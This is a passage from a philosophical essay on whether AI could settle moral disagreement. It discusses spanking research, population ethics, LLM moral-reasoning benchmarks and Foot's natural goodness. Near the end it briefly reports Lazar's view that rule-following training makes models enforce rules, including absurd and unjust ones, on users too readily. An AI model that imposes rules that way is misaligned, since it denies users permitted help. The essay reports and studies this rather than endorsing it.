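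Any disagreement that remained would be residual moral disagreement, the kind two people still have when they agree on every fact they can state without moral words. The qualification "without moral words" is needed because, for a naturalist, any disagreement about right and wrong is also a disagreement about some natural fact. The physical punishment of children is a good case for judging how much disagreement might remain, since people disagree about it strongly and researchers have studied it for decades.

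### The evidence on physical punishment

Spanking, which usually means hitting a child on the bottom with an open hand, is the most common form of physical punishment. *Physical punishment of children* (Heilmann, Holland and colleagues, 2026) cites a Unicef estimate that adults physically punish over a billion of the world's 2.4 billion children each year.

The best-known summary of the research on spanking, *Spanking and child outcomes* (Gershoff and Grogan-Kaylor, 2016), is a meta-analysis that pooled 111 results from earlier studies, covering 160,927 children. It grouped the results into 17 averages, 13 of which showed a statistically significant link between spanking and a worse outcome. *The Strength of the Causal Evidence Against Physical Punishment of Children* (Gershoff, Goodman and colleagues, 2018) reports that the results came from 75 studies and gives the overall effect as 0.33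 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.29 to 0.38. If children's scores follow a bell curve, an effect of that size means about 63% of spanked children do worse than the average child whose parents don't spank.

Only 30% of those studies came from outside the United States. Some psychologists had suggested that physical punishment does less harm where it is normal, because children there expect and accept it. Jorge Cuartas, Gershoff and three colleagues tested this in a 2025 meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*, which covered 92 low- and middle-income countries. According to NYU Steinhardt, where Cuartas works, they analysed 195 studies (Heilmann and colleagues say 189) and found that physical punishment was linked to worse results on 16 of 19 outcomes, including mental health, language and school performance. They found no link with the other three (cognitive skills,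 motor skills and child labour) and no benefits. Gershoff is one of Heilmann's co-authors and also worked on both meta-analyses and the 2018 review, so these sources agree partly because they share an author.

### Why a good predictor can be wrong about causes

Suppose that researchers follow 1,000 children, half of them in families under severe strain from poverty or a parent's depression. The figures are invented.

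| Family | Spanked children with behaviour problems | Other children with behaviour problems |
|---|---|---|
| Under severe strain | 160 of 400 (40%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Not under severe strain | 10 of 100 (10%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| All families | 170 of 500 (34%) | 80 of 500 (16%) |

An AI that knew only which children had been spanked would correctly predict that those children are about twice as likely to have behaviour problems. But if every parent stopped spanking, the rate of behaviour problems wouldn't change, because in this example strain causes both the spanking and the problems. Statisticians call this confounding. The AI's predictions would stay accurate as long as families behaved as before, so their accuracy wouldn't reveal that spanking isn't the cause.

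A first-hand account of the 2016 meta-analysis in The Conversation concedes that the link it found between spanking and children's problems cannot prove that spanking causes them. WHO, the United Nations health agency, lists disability, parental depression, parents' substance use and poverty among the things that make physical punishment more likely, and any of them could also affect how a child develops. The causation could also run the other way, since difficult children provoke more spanking.

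Researchers can't randomly assign children to be hit, so they use other methods. In one study that Gershoff and colleagues describe, researchers matched families on 38 characteristics, including the children's earlier behaviour, and compared 9,479 children whose parents had spanked them with 2,479 whose parents never had. Teachers reported more aggression and defiance among the spanked children one and two years later, though no more anxiety or sadness. Researchers have also run randomized trials of programmes that lead parents to spank less. In a trial of Head Start, an American preschool programme, parents in the programme cut down on spanking more than other parents did, and their children's aggression fell as the spanking did. This is better evidence than a correlation alone, but Head Start does many other things for families, and one of those could have reduced the aggression.

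The main dissenter is Robert Larzelere, a psychologist at Oklahoma State University. *Does spanking harm child development?* (Dolan, 2024) describes a meta-analysis in which Larzelere and three colleagues pooled 47 studies that followed 12,727 children over time. After they adjusted for the children's initial behavior, spanking explained less than 1% of the differences in how the children turned out. For aggression and defiance, the figure was 0.64%.

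That is closer to the 2016 result than it sounds. If the spanked and unspanked groups are about equal in size, an effect of 0.33 standard deviations explains only between 2% and 3% of the differences between children, and 0.64% corresponds to an effect of about 0.16. So by this method Larzelere's estimate of the harm is roughly half of Gershoff and Grogan-Kaylor's.

The more serious disagreement is about the direction of the effect. Larzelere's team got the 0.64% by comparing children who had started with the same scores. When they instead compared how much each child's score had changed, spanking seemed to reduce bad behaviour very slightly. Either method can mislead. In the first, a spanked child who starts with the same score as an unspanked one may just be having an unusually good week, and when he goes back to normal it will look as though spanking made him worse. In the second, children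 whose parents spank them during a bad spell will often improve anyway, and it will look as though spanking helped. Data on more children wouldn't show which method is right. To find out, an AI would need to know why these parents spanked their children when they did, or find cases where something unrelated to the child changed what the parents did.

### Which moral conclusions move

If an AI found such cases and everybody accepted its results, those results would determine whether several moral claims about spanking are true.

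Existing evidence already weighs against some parents' claim that they have to spank because nothing else works on a defiant child. Larzelere recommends two open-handed swats for children aged two to six who refuse to stay in time-out, based on small randomized trials from the 1980s. But he told Dolan that in the same clinic a short time alone in a room worked just as well on average, although the researchers weren't sure that rooms at home would be as suitable. Gershoff and colleagues add that the groups in these trials differed in obedience from the start, and that the advantage of spanking is no longer significant after correcting for this.

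Better models could also refute the claim that spanking is wrong because it makes children aggressive. If rare, mild spanking turned out not to have that effect, somebody who opposed it only for that reason ought to change her mind. *An argument against spanking* relies instead on the claim that accepting mild spanking makes it more likely that some adults will go on to punish children severely. Heilmann and colleagues report a Canadian finding that 75% of physical abuse cases began as physical punishment, but the argument depends on how often punishment turns into abuse. If parents spank 100,000 children and there are 400 cases of abuse, 300 of which began as punishment, the 75% figure is correct, but only three in a thousand spanked children were abused in this way. An AI with linked family and hospital records could estimate the actual rate.

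Other objections to spanking don't depend on its later effects. Lenta, in *Corporal Punishment*, argues that all corporal punishment violates a child's right to security of the person and right not to be subjected to degrading punishment. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child appeals to the child's dignity, physical integrity and equal protection under the law. If a manager slapped an employee for being late, we would judge that he had wronged her without needing a study of her mental health. Anyone who thinks children have the same claim not to be hit can accept a finding that spanking is harmless and still think it wrong.

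Evidence matters even to this view. Whether a punishment is degrading depends partly on how it feels to the child, and Heilmann and colleagues cite interviews in which children described distress and confusion. Most people would also let the right give way in an emergency, and many defenders of children's rights would hesitate to insist on it if a couple of swats were the only thing that kept toddlers from running into traffic. Learning that spanking has no such benefit removes the best reason for overriding the right, but it doesn't show that the right exists. Someone who thinks that parents' authority includes a right to smack could accept the same findings without changing his mind.

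This is a fairly good result for the optimist. If the evidence of harm holds up, a parent who cares only about consequences and a parent who believes in rights should both stop spanking, even if they disagree about why. They would disagree about what to do only if spanking proved harmless or useful.

Whether governments should ban physical punishment depends on further facts. Heilmann and colleagues cite a comparison of 88 countries in which those with bans had 31% lower rates of physical aggression among young people. That comparison has the same weakness as the invented table, because countries that ban smacking probably differ from the others in many ways that affect how much teenagers fight. Their evidence from Wales bears more directly on the worry that a ban would turn ordinary parents into criminals, since no parent there received a criminal conviction in the first three years.

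### How to tell whether an AI predicts people well

Researchers have several ways to test how well AI systems predict human behaviour, and each provides different evidence about whether the systems could help with a dispute like this one.

In a forecasting tournament, entrants give probabilities for events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in any model's training data. Organisers often use the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. But tournaments need questions that will have clear answers fairly soon, such as whether a parliament will pass a smacking ban by December. Moral disputes depend on questions such as whether the ban will have made children's lives better in twenty years, and a good tournament score is only indirect evidence of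 skill at answering those.

Predicting the results of experiments is closer to what is needed, because an experiment compares what happens with and without some intervention. The experiments have to be unpublished, or the model may have seen the results in training. Researchers also have to check the size of the predicted effects, not only whether the predictions correlate with the results. Suppose that three leaflets reduce parents' support for spanking by 1, 2 and 3 percentage points, and a model predicts 4, 8 and 12. The correlation is perfect, but a health department that relied on the model would expect four times the actual benefit. And even if a model predicted the effects of leaflets well, there is no trial of years of spanking to check its predictions about spanking itself.

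Researchers can also ask a language model to answer a survey as thousands of different people, such as a 45-year-old nurse or a retired farmer, and compare the answers with a real sample's. The simulated people may be too alike. If half of a town strongly supports a policy and half strongly opposes it, a simulation in which everyone is neutral would get the average right but miss the conflict.

Even a perfect simulation of people would reproduce their mistakes. Gershoff and colleagues report that over 80% of American parents spank their children, largely because they believe it works. A model that imitated these parents accurately would reproduce that belief in its output. The children are in a better position to know what spanking does to them, but most are too young to have written anything a model could be trained on.

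### Measuring welfare

The 2025 meta-analysis lists approval of violence among its 16 bad outcomes. Most of us would agree it is bad for a child to grow up approving of violence, but it isn't bad in the way that poor sleep is. A warrior society might have counted it as a benefit. The researchers had to judge what is good for people, or good in people, before they could count anything as a harm.

Obedience raises the same difficulty. Researchers often treat it as a good outcome, and parents usually want more of it. But a child who obeys at once because he is frightened would score well, and he is probably no better off than one who argues.

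Now suppose that an AI discovers that some strict kind of upbringing slightly improves children's marks, leaves their day-to-day mood unchanged, and makes them less close to their parents for life. Whether it is good for them depends on what welfare is:

- If welfare is a matter of how a life feels, the upbringing makes little difference to the children, unless the distance from their parents makes them unhappy later.
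- If it consists of getting what you want, the answer depends on whether they care more about marks or about their parents.
- If close relationships are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them, the children have lost something important.

An AI could measure marks, mood and closeness precisely without learning which is the right measure of welfare. Averaging them would not solve this, because the AI would still have to decide how much each one counts.

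Railton would have us ask the children's fully informed selves. In practice, the closest we can come is to ask adults how they feel about their own upbringing, and many parents who spank say they were spanked and turned out fine. They know what it was like, but if physical punishment makes people more likely to approve of violence, as the 2025 meta-analysis suggests it may, their approval of spanking could be an effect of having been spanked.

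Welfare research is still useful. An upbringing that leaves children sicker, sadder, lonelier and worse at reading is bad for them on every plausible theory of welfare. The choice of theory matters when some measures improve and others worsen, and better measurement will probably reveal more of these cases as well as resolve some.

### Whether facts could remove almost all disagreement

Michael Dickens takes a much more optimistic view in Philosophical Multicore's *Notes on the possibility of moral progress* (2026). He expects that discovering facts could eventually eliminate almost all moral disagreement, and that AI smarter than humans should be better at discovering them. He focuses on disagreements that seem to be purely about values, setting aside easy cases such as whether to bulldoze a building that may have people in it.

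One of Dickens's examples is the dispute between classical utilitarians, who give happiness and suffering equal weight, and negative utilitarians, who give suffering more. He guesses that negative utilitarians have been misled because the worst human suffering is far more intense than the greatest human happiness. If we could compare experiences directly, he thinks, the dispute would end. Such comparisons could plausibly persuade somebody who became a negative utilitarian by thinking about torture, but they wouldn't persuade somebody who thinks that a pain matters more than an equally intense pleasure.

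A better model of society also wouldn't supply many of the facts he appeals to. He suggests that if personal identity has no deep metaphysical reality, we can't hold that making existing people better off matters in a way that creating happy new people does not. But we won't find out what personal identity is by collecting more data, and even if we knew, his conclusion would need the further premise that only deep metaphysical differences can matter morally. A critic could reply that friendship matters a great deal even though it has no deep metaphysical reality either.

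Dickens can't imagine any investigation supporting or undermining certain beliefs, including that pleasure is good, that other people's experiences matter, that nothing except experience is good or bad in itself, and that everyone's experiences matter equally. He regards the first two as uncontroversial and admits he sees no way to resolve disputes about the others. So "almost all" may be right as a count of disagreements, but the exceptions include some principles that the rest of ethics depends on.

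### A disagreement that survives every natural fact

Population ethics is about how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Totalists rank outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, *w*. Critical-level theorists rank them by the sum of *w* − *c*, where *c* is a level of welfare higher than the point at which a life becomes worth living. On their view, an extra life makes the world better only if that person's welfare is above *c*.

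Take two possible futures and set the critical level at 5.

| | Small future | Large future |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10 billion | 1,000 billion |
| Welfare of each person | 50 | 1 |
| Value according to totalists | 500 billion | 1,000 billion |
| Value according to critical-level theorists | 450 billion | −4,000 billion |

Both sides can accept the first two rows, along with anything else an AI might tell them about how these people live, and still rank the futures in opposite orders. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), a blogger's case for eventually leaving most high-stakes decisions to AI, describes how large the disagreement could be. By totalist standards, the future that critical-level theorists consider ideal might contain only about 1% of the value it could have had, while critical-level theorists might consider the totalist's ideal worse than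 nothing.

Totalism and critical-level theory agree about which of two policies is better when both leave the same number of people alive, because the critical level then subtracts the same amount from each. Their disagreement might therefore never affect the decisions of a hospital board, but it would matter for advice on family planning or on whether to settle other planets, where the options lead to different numbers of people.

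Dickens thinks facts could help even here. He blames resistance to the large future on scope insensitivity, our tendency to respond to a billion people much as we respond to a million. Psychologists can measure that tendency, and it may explain why some people dislike the large future. But the two theories disagree even about a single person. Suppose a couple could have a child whose welfare would be 2, a life slightly worth living, and that this would affect nobody else. The totalist says the child would make the world a little better, and the critical-level theorist says a little worse. Neither has to imagine a large number, so scope insensitivity can't explain their disagreement.

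Elsewhere in the same essay, Dickens treats the totalist view as a consequence of his principle that everyone's experiences matter equally, which is one of the beliefs he says facts can't settle. That seems the better description, though the principle doesn't obviously lead to totalism. Critical-level theorists also treat everyone alike, because they subtract the same amount for each person.

The AI in this example has already reported everything it can about the child's health, moods, friendships and prospects, and the couple still don't know whether the theory that counts the child's life as an improvement is true. That remains so even if, as a naturalist can insist, one side is mistaken about a natural fact, namely what goodness is.

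Bentham's Bulldog suggests that, if there are no moral facts, the AI could compromise by working out what people would believe after ideal reflection and acting as a parliament of those views would. If half of them became totalists, 30% came to care only about people who exist anyway, and 20% became critical-level theorists, each theory would get that share of the votes. This parliament might well produce a future that all three groups could accept, but a moral realist would also want to know whether the most popular theory was right.

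## How well current AI systems judge moral cases

An AI adviser needs moral judgment as well as facts. Researchers usually test a language model's moral judgment by giving it a short description of a dilemma and scoring its answer. Many recent results are discouraging, but *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) argues that one of the most ambitious tests underestimated the models.

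### A second look at MoReBench

MoReBench, which Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues published in 2025, tests how well models analyze moral dilemmas. It contains 1,000 dilemmas, each with criteria that philosophers wrote for judging an analysis of it. One criterion might be that the analysis identifies who will be affected. The model under test writes an analysis, and a second model decides whether it meets each criterion. Even leading models score only about 60–75%.

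Zhu and Lazar object that the philosophers and the models had different tasks. The philosophers listed the things that might matter, whereas the models wrote a single argument, and a good argument leaves things out. So Zhu and Lazar had seven models write their own lists for 100 of the dilemmas, and measured how much of the philosophers' lists the models' lists covered.

| Model | Score for its analysis | Score for its list |
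|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1 | 85.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2 |

This is good evidence that the models can identify what philosophers consider relevant. It is weaker evidence that they reason well, since a model that lists many considerations will usually include the relevant ones. Results from the last four models in the table, all of them small, suggest the same caution. LLaMA 3.1 8B covered more of the philosophers' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, although its analyses scored far lower.

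Zhu and Lazar also found fault with the criteria. Under MoReBench's instructions, each criterion should describe something most good answers would include, but many required more than that or combined two requirements. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 rewrite the criteria that broke the rule and Gemini 3.1 Pro review the changes. This altered 44% of the 11,450 criteria and raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3 for the same answers.

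Some increase was inevitable, because a more general criterion is easier to meet. The new scores also hardly separate strong models from weak ones. The small model Gemma 3 4B gets 89.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 gets 90.2. Zhu and Lazar suggest that even small models may pick up enough moral knowledge from their initial training on text. The revised test may also be too easy to show which models reason well. Zhu and Lazar concede that without people doing the same analyses, we can't tell whether a score of 60% is above or below human level.

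### Answers that change with the wording

A model can identify what matters in a dilemma and still give unreliable verdicts. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' moral choices could change when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They concluded that earlier findings about how closely models agree with people could not be upheld.

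Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported a similar problem in 2025. They asked models whether they approved of an action and, separately, whether they opposed it. The models too often gave the same answer to both questions, and were much more prone to this than people were.

In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tested whether newer models still do this by collecting 1.35 million answers to 20 established dilemmas from ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Some still have a large bias. With extended reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said no to both questions so often that its bias was 0.91 out of a maximum of 1. Huang traced 0.70 of this to the word "no" and the other 0.21 to the order of the options. Switching reasoning on reduced the bias by 0.70.

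GPT-5.6-Luna, a more recent model, would pass an ordinary check for this bias. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and varied their order, the model still leaned towards whichever option affirmed the statement, by 0.42 with no reasoning and 0.22 with the most reasoning. Claude Opus 5 showed several kinds of bias without reasoning and very little at its maximum reasoning setting. All 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting showed at least one statistically detectable bias. Huang tested each combination for several kinds of bias without correcting for multiple comparisons, so a few of the small biases may be due to chance, but the large ones are not.

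The models were much steadier when they could state a decision in their own words. Two other models read each statement and recorded what it had decided, and they agreed with each other 99.3% of the time. These decisions also closely matched the scores the original models gave when Huang asked them to rate each course of action (median correlation 0.87). Much of the instability therefore comes from forcing the models to answer in one word, and a researcher who avoids this can find a fairly stable opinion.

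Free text wouldn't remove every irrelevant influence, though. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that models' choices changed when researchers added emotional material with no bearing on the case, much as if someone mentioned a sad film before asking whether to return a lost wallet. Negative material made models less likely to choose the kind or helpful action, and positive material made them more likely to. The shifts could exceed 30%, even when the right answer was fairly clear. People's moral judgments may also depend on irrelevant things like background noise, but models that share our errors are not much use for correcting them.

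### The preference for doing nothing

Cheung and colleagues also found that models favour inaction more strongly than people do. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *OMIT the Action* that this result rests on 13 pairs of cases and a few models, and built a test with 218 pairs.

In one pair of cases, you have hit a deer with your car and left it lying in the road in pain. Your friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, he is waiting for your instruction, and the question is whether you will tell him to kill it. In the second, he is about to kill it, and the question is whether you will stop him. A model that answers no both times lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second, which Lee and colleagues count as omission bias. They call answering yes both times action bias.

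| Model | No to both | Yes to both | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25% | 2% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | under 1% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12% | 15% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 9% | 85% |

Lee and colleagues tested 13 models, and every one showed some omission bias. In each of the three families where they could compare two sizes, the larger model showed less. But the newer models didn't consistently do better than GPT-4o, which is from 2024. The rates would be lower for ordinary dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues chose dilemmas on which a model imitating five different moral theories had given conflicting answers. For the eight models in their main test, the average rate of omission bias was 30% on these dilemmas and 17% on a random sample from the full pool.

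Telling those eight models to think step by step cut the average from 30% to 14%. However, the share of pairs in which they said yes to both rose from 6% to 14%, so the instruction replaced some of one bias with the other.

Two noes may not always be a mistake. Many philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and someone with that view might refuse to have the deer killed but also think it isn't her place to stop her friend. That defence is much less convincing in another of Lee and colleagues' examples, where a model advises a patient to go ahead with an operation if it is already scheduled, but not to schedule it otherwise. The effects of labels are more clearly errors, since no moral theory makes an act's wrongness depend on whether it is labelled "(A)".

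### Relevant facts that nobody has flagged

Most test cases are short, and nearly every detail in them matters. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) examined how much this helps the models, testing GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Seth Lazar worked on both this study and the more favourable one.

In the first experiment, the models and 22 members of the public answered questions about 12 published cases. The five questions were which features mattered morally, how much they mattered, why they mattered, what to conclude, and what else the respondent would want to know. The researchers picked the best human answer to each case, and 590 other people then compared pairs of answers without being told which came from a model. No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any of the five questions. GPT-4o did best at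 identifying the relevant features, but its lead was modest. Its score implies that people would prefer its answer to the human one about 58% of the time.

For the second experiment, the researchers wrote 12 new cases and buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. Several of the models now did significantly worse than people at picking out the relevant facts. Real hospital records resemble these cases more than they resemble the published ones.

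This result could well be out of date, since all six models are old by the field's standards. But the high scores that Zhu and Lazar report for newer models don't overturn it, because MoReBench's dilemmas are carefully prepared too. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that a model could write excellent criteria and still fail in messier settings where it has to notice for itself what matters.

### What a test should score

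Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate models' moral competence (*Beyond Verdicts*, 2026) and found that 75% compare the models' verdicts with answers treated as correct, such as the majority view of paid raters. They think this is usually a mistake because reasonable people disagree on most complicated moral questions. To get a single answer, a researcher has to combine their opinions, and different ways of combining them can give different results.

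The combined answers may not even be consistent. Suppose three raters agree that Tom wronged his friend if and only if he promised to come to dinner and had no good excuse for missing it.

| | He promised | He had no good excuse | He wronged his friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each rater is consistent, but the majority answers contradict the rule all three raters accept. A model that reasoned perfectly from the first two majority answers would get the third one wrong.

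Snoswell and colleagues would instead assess whether a model is reasonable, meaning that its verdicts fall within an acceptable range, it supports them with adequate reasons, it treats similar cases alike, and its mistakes are understandable. Only 15% of the papers assessed whether verdicts were reasonable, 41% assessed consistency, and none assessed whether the reasons a model gave had actually led to its verdict.

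This standard is sensible for an adviser who has to work with people of different views, which is largely what Snoswell and colleagues have in mind, but it suits a moral inquirer less well. In Virginia in 1750, most of the people likely to be asked would have put slavery within the acceptable range, and many would have thought it unreasonable to demand that every slave be freed at once. A model would have lost marks for answering that they should be, even though that answer was right. Snoswell and colleagues could reply that the model might still have scored well on reasons and consistency, but the same graders would have judged its reasons too.

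Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that most evaluations measure what a model values and neglect whether it can apply moral principles to cases. In the first task, the model predicts how the members of some population would judge a question. In the second, it derives a verdict from a moral theory's principles and the relevant features of the case.

A model could predict most people's moral judgments without being able to reason from a moral theory, or the reverse. It might know that most people would forgive a starving man for stealing bread, but be unable to produce a valid argument from any theory. Or it might correctly work out what a strict Kantian would say about the theft, even though most people would reject the conclusion. A high score on a questionnaire about caring whether people suffer harm doesn't show that a model has either ability, because a utilitarian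 and a Kantian can both care about harm and still disagree about what to do.

Kierans and colleagues want experts to compile what each major moral theory implies across many cases, so that researchers can grade AI systems' derivations from those theories. This would fill a gap, but the test would not show which theories are false, and a valid derivation from a false theory can lead to a false verdict.

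### Advice that readers trust

Earlier research measured how wise models seemed. In 2025, Danica Dillion and three colleagues had readers compare moral advice from GPT-4o with advice from a newspaper's ethics columnist. In Zhu and Lazar's summary, the model could rival the columnist in perceived moral expertise.

Readers' opinions of moral advice depend partly on where they think it came from. *A moral Turing test*, a study that included the older model GPT-3.5, reports that participants often couldn't tell whether a person or a model had written a moral justification. They agreed more with justifications they believed a person had written, regardless of the true author. Even without that bias, readers can recognise advice as good only by standards they already have.

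### Competence and discovery

In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar judges that today's systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person. That may be true, but all these tests measure agreement with human judgment or the quality of a model's reasoning, not whether a model has discovered a moral fact that the graders didn't know.

Medicine had the same problem. In 1846, a student who wrote in an exam that doctors should wash their hands before delivering babies would probably have gained no marks for it. The exam could show that he knew the medicine of his day, which is useful to know about anybody who hopes to improve on it, but it couldn't show that he had gone further. (A test for moral discoveries would need a different design.)

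Consistency tests don't need an answer key and can find some errors, but they leave the overall error rate uncertain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured opposite outcomes in about 18% of Lee and colleagues' pairs. If each dilemma has one right outcome, exactly one of the two answers in each of those pairs is wrong, so at least 9% of all its answers are wrong. In the other 82% of pairs, the two answers favoured the same outcome, but both could be right or both wrong. The true error rate could therefore be anything from 9% to 91%.

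This research still helps a naturalist with one worry about an AI moral inquirer, which was that it might be unable to pick out the moral facts among all the natural ones. Zhu and Lazar's results suggest that models can at least find most of what philosophers would pick out, if somebody has described the case clearly. If Boyd is right that our moral beliefs are a good enough starting point, a model that has absorbed them has that starting point too, and it can apply those beliefs to far more cases than a person could.

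The models' lists also included considerations that the philosophers had missed. Across 100 dilemmas and 11 models, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 instances of a consideration that appeared only in a model's list and 2,542 that appeared only in the philosophers'. MoReBench gives no credit for the models' extra points. About 45% of these points concerned practical wisdom or how to frame the problem, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion, and Zhu and Lazar accept that some may not be moral considerations. But deception or manipulation came up 185 times in the models' extra points and 23 times in the philosophers', and humiliation or shame came up 47 times and 4 times, respectively.

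This is the most promising evidence here for a naturalist. If a philosopher read one of these points and agreed that she had overlooked it, she would have learned something about that case from the model. Her principles would stay the same, though, as with the research on babies' pain.

Lazar asks whether we would learn anything about the basis of moral concepts if models trained in different ways came to represent them similarly. Agreement between a mercury thermometer and an electrical one is good evidence about the temperature because they work differently. Language models are less independent, since their developers train them on much of the same text and often in similar ways. Lazar thinks that training models to obey rules has made them enforce rules on their users too readily, including absurd and unjust ones. If several companies made that mistake, their models would agree on wrong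 judgments.

Moral agreement between models would be stronger evidence for moral realism if the models were trained separately on the writings of societies that had little contact with each other. A sceptic could attribute the agreement to human nature, since people everywhere get hungry, fall ill and need friends. But Boyd thinks goodness consists largely in meeting such needs, so he could accept that explanation and still count the agreement as evidence for his view.

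## Natural goodness and whether an outsider can study human flourishing

Neo-Aristotelian naturalists would accept, as Boyd would, that moral agreement can be traced to human nature. They hold that human nature sets the standard for a good human being, much as a wolf's nature sets the standard for a good wolf. Philippa Foot, Rosalind Hursthouse and Michael Thompson are the view's best-known modern defenders. If they are right, moral knowledge is knowledge about humans, and an AI is not human. It might study us as a zoologist studies wolves, or it might lack knowledge that people have only because they are human.

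### Why "good" needs a noun

The view starts from a point about grammar. In *Good and Evil* (1956), Geach compares a red car with a good car. Suppose you can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with better eyesight can see that it is a car. Together you know that it is a red car. But you couldn't learn that it was a good car by one of you finding out that it was good and the other that it was a car. Geach calls "good" an attributive adjective, meaning that what counts as good depends on the noun that follows. "Big" works the same way, since a big flea is not a big animal.

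This doesn't make goodness a matter of taste. Geach compares "good" with "the square of". We can't square every number by multiplying it by the same number, but each number has a definite square. Similarly, good knives and good stomachs have little in common, but anyone who knows what a stomach does can find out whether a particular stomach is a good one.

Geach concludes that nothing is simply good or bad. He thinks it is senseless to ask whether Caesar's murder was a good or bad event, though it was a bad thing to happen to a living organism and a good fate for a man who wanted to be worshipped. If he is right, the rankings of whole futures that totalists and critical-level theorists argue over are senseless too. That is hard to believe, because a future in which everyone is in agony is surely worse than one in which everyone is well.

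Even if "good" always needs a noun, it isn't clear what makes someone a good human being. We can say what makes a good knife because people make knives to cut things, but nobody designed human beings for a purpose. Geach admits that there is "much more difficulty" in getting from "man" to "good man". One possible approach is to look at living things in general, because we call a wolf's eyes good or bad even though nobody designed wolves either.

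### Judgments about a form of life

In *Apprehending Human Form*, Thompson (2007) imagines a jellyfish expert who finds a strange specimen on a distant reef. She takes it for a deformed member of a familiar species, the cross jelly. Then she finds that this reef and another many miles away are full of them, and realises that they are healthy members of an unknown species, which she names the umbrella jelly. As she studies the species, she makes five kinds of judgment about it, and neo-Aristotelians think that we make the same five kinds about people.

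| What the judgment is about | Jellyfish | People |
|---|---|---|
| Which form of life an individual has | This is an umbrella jelly | Sam is a human being |
| How that form of life goes | The umbrella jelly has 144 tentacles | Humans make and keep promises |
| What is happening with an individual | This jelly is swimming upwards | Sam is breaking his promise |
| Whether an individual is sound or defective | This jelly is defective because it has lost a tentacle | Sam is unjust |
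| What counts as a defect in general | An umbrella jelly with a missing tentacle is defective | Breaking promises for convenience is a defect in a human being |

The second row matters most. Thompson calls judgments of this kind natural-historical judgments, and "wolves hunt in packs" is another. They belong to a connected account of how a creature lives, in which each part helps to explain others. They aren't statistical claims, since a jellyfish expert will write that the egg develops into a polyp and then into an adult, although nearly all the eggs die first. They don't express wishes either, since a farmer who would like every wolf to starve can agree that wolves hunt in packs.

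The account also supplies a standard for judging an organism as a member of its species. Short tentacles would be a deformity in a cross jelly but not in an umbrella jelly. Vets and gardeners rely on such standards, and an AI with enough observations of a new species could presumably work out the standards for that species.

### From the defective wolf to the defective human

Foot extends the idea to people in *Natural Goodness* (2001). Levy (2009) explains that Foot evaluates a trait by the part it usually plays in the life of the species, not by its results on one occasion. A slow deer is defective even if a faster one happens to run into a trap. Some defects do no harm to the animal that has them, as with a honeybee that doesn't dance to show the others where the nectar is, or a wolf that eats the kill but takes no part in the hunt.

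For Foot, an unjust person is defective in the same sense. Humans can't get much done alone or by force, so they depend on trusting each other's word. One of her examples is an explorer who had promised his servant never to photograph him. He was tempted to take a picture while the man was asleep, when nobody would have known and no obvious harm would have followed, but he kept his promise. Foot thinks he acted well because of the part trust plays in human life generally.

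Foot had once relied on a different argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) recounts that in 1959 she compared the virtues to sound limbs and argued that everyone has an interest in acquiring them. The wolf that skips the hunt doesn't fit that argument, since it gets the meat without the danger. In *Foot's Grammar of Goodness*, Micah Lott still argues that what is good for a living thing is inseparable from its being good as a thing of its kind, but the wolf is a hard case for his view.

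Hursthouse's *On Virtue Ethics* (1999) states the standard more explicitly. Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command* lists her four ends as survival, reproduction, pleasure or freedom from pain, and the well-being of the social group. We evaluate a social animal by how well its body, desires and behaviour serve these ends in the way characteristic of its species. Hursthouse asks, for example, whether a completely impartial benevolence could be a virtue in humans, given how much children depend on parents who love them more than they love strangers. Research on child development bears on that question.

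But the ends don't determine which ways of pursuing them are good. Moral Apologetics attributes this objection to the philosopher John Hare. The members of a clan that lives by raiding its neighbours could survive, have many children, enjoy themselves and be devoted to one another. They would do well on all four ends even though they rob and murder people.

Hursthouse answers by appealing to reason. Other animals have a few characteristic ways of living and can't choose between them. Humans live in many different ways, and she considers it characteristic of us that we can do whatever we rightly see we have reason to do. So if the raiders fail, it is because they have no good reason to treat their neighbours as prey. That is the right explanation, but it doesn't follow from the four ends.

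### Whether biology supports any of this

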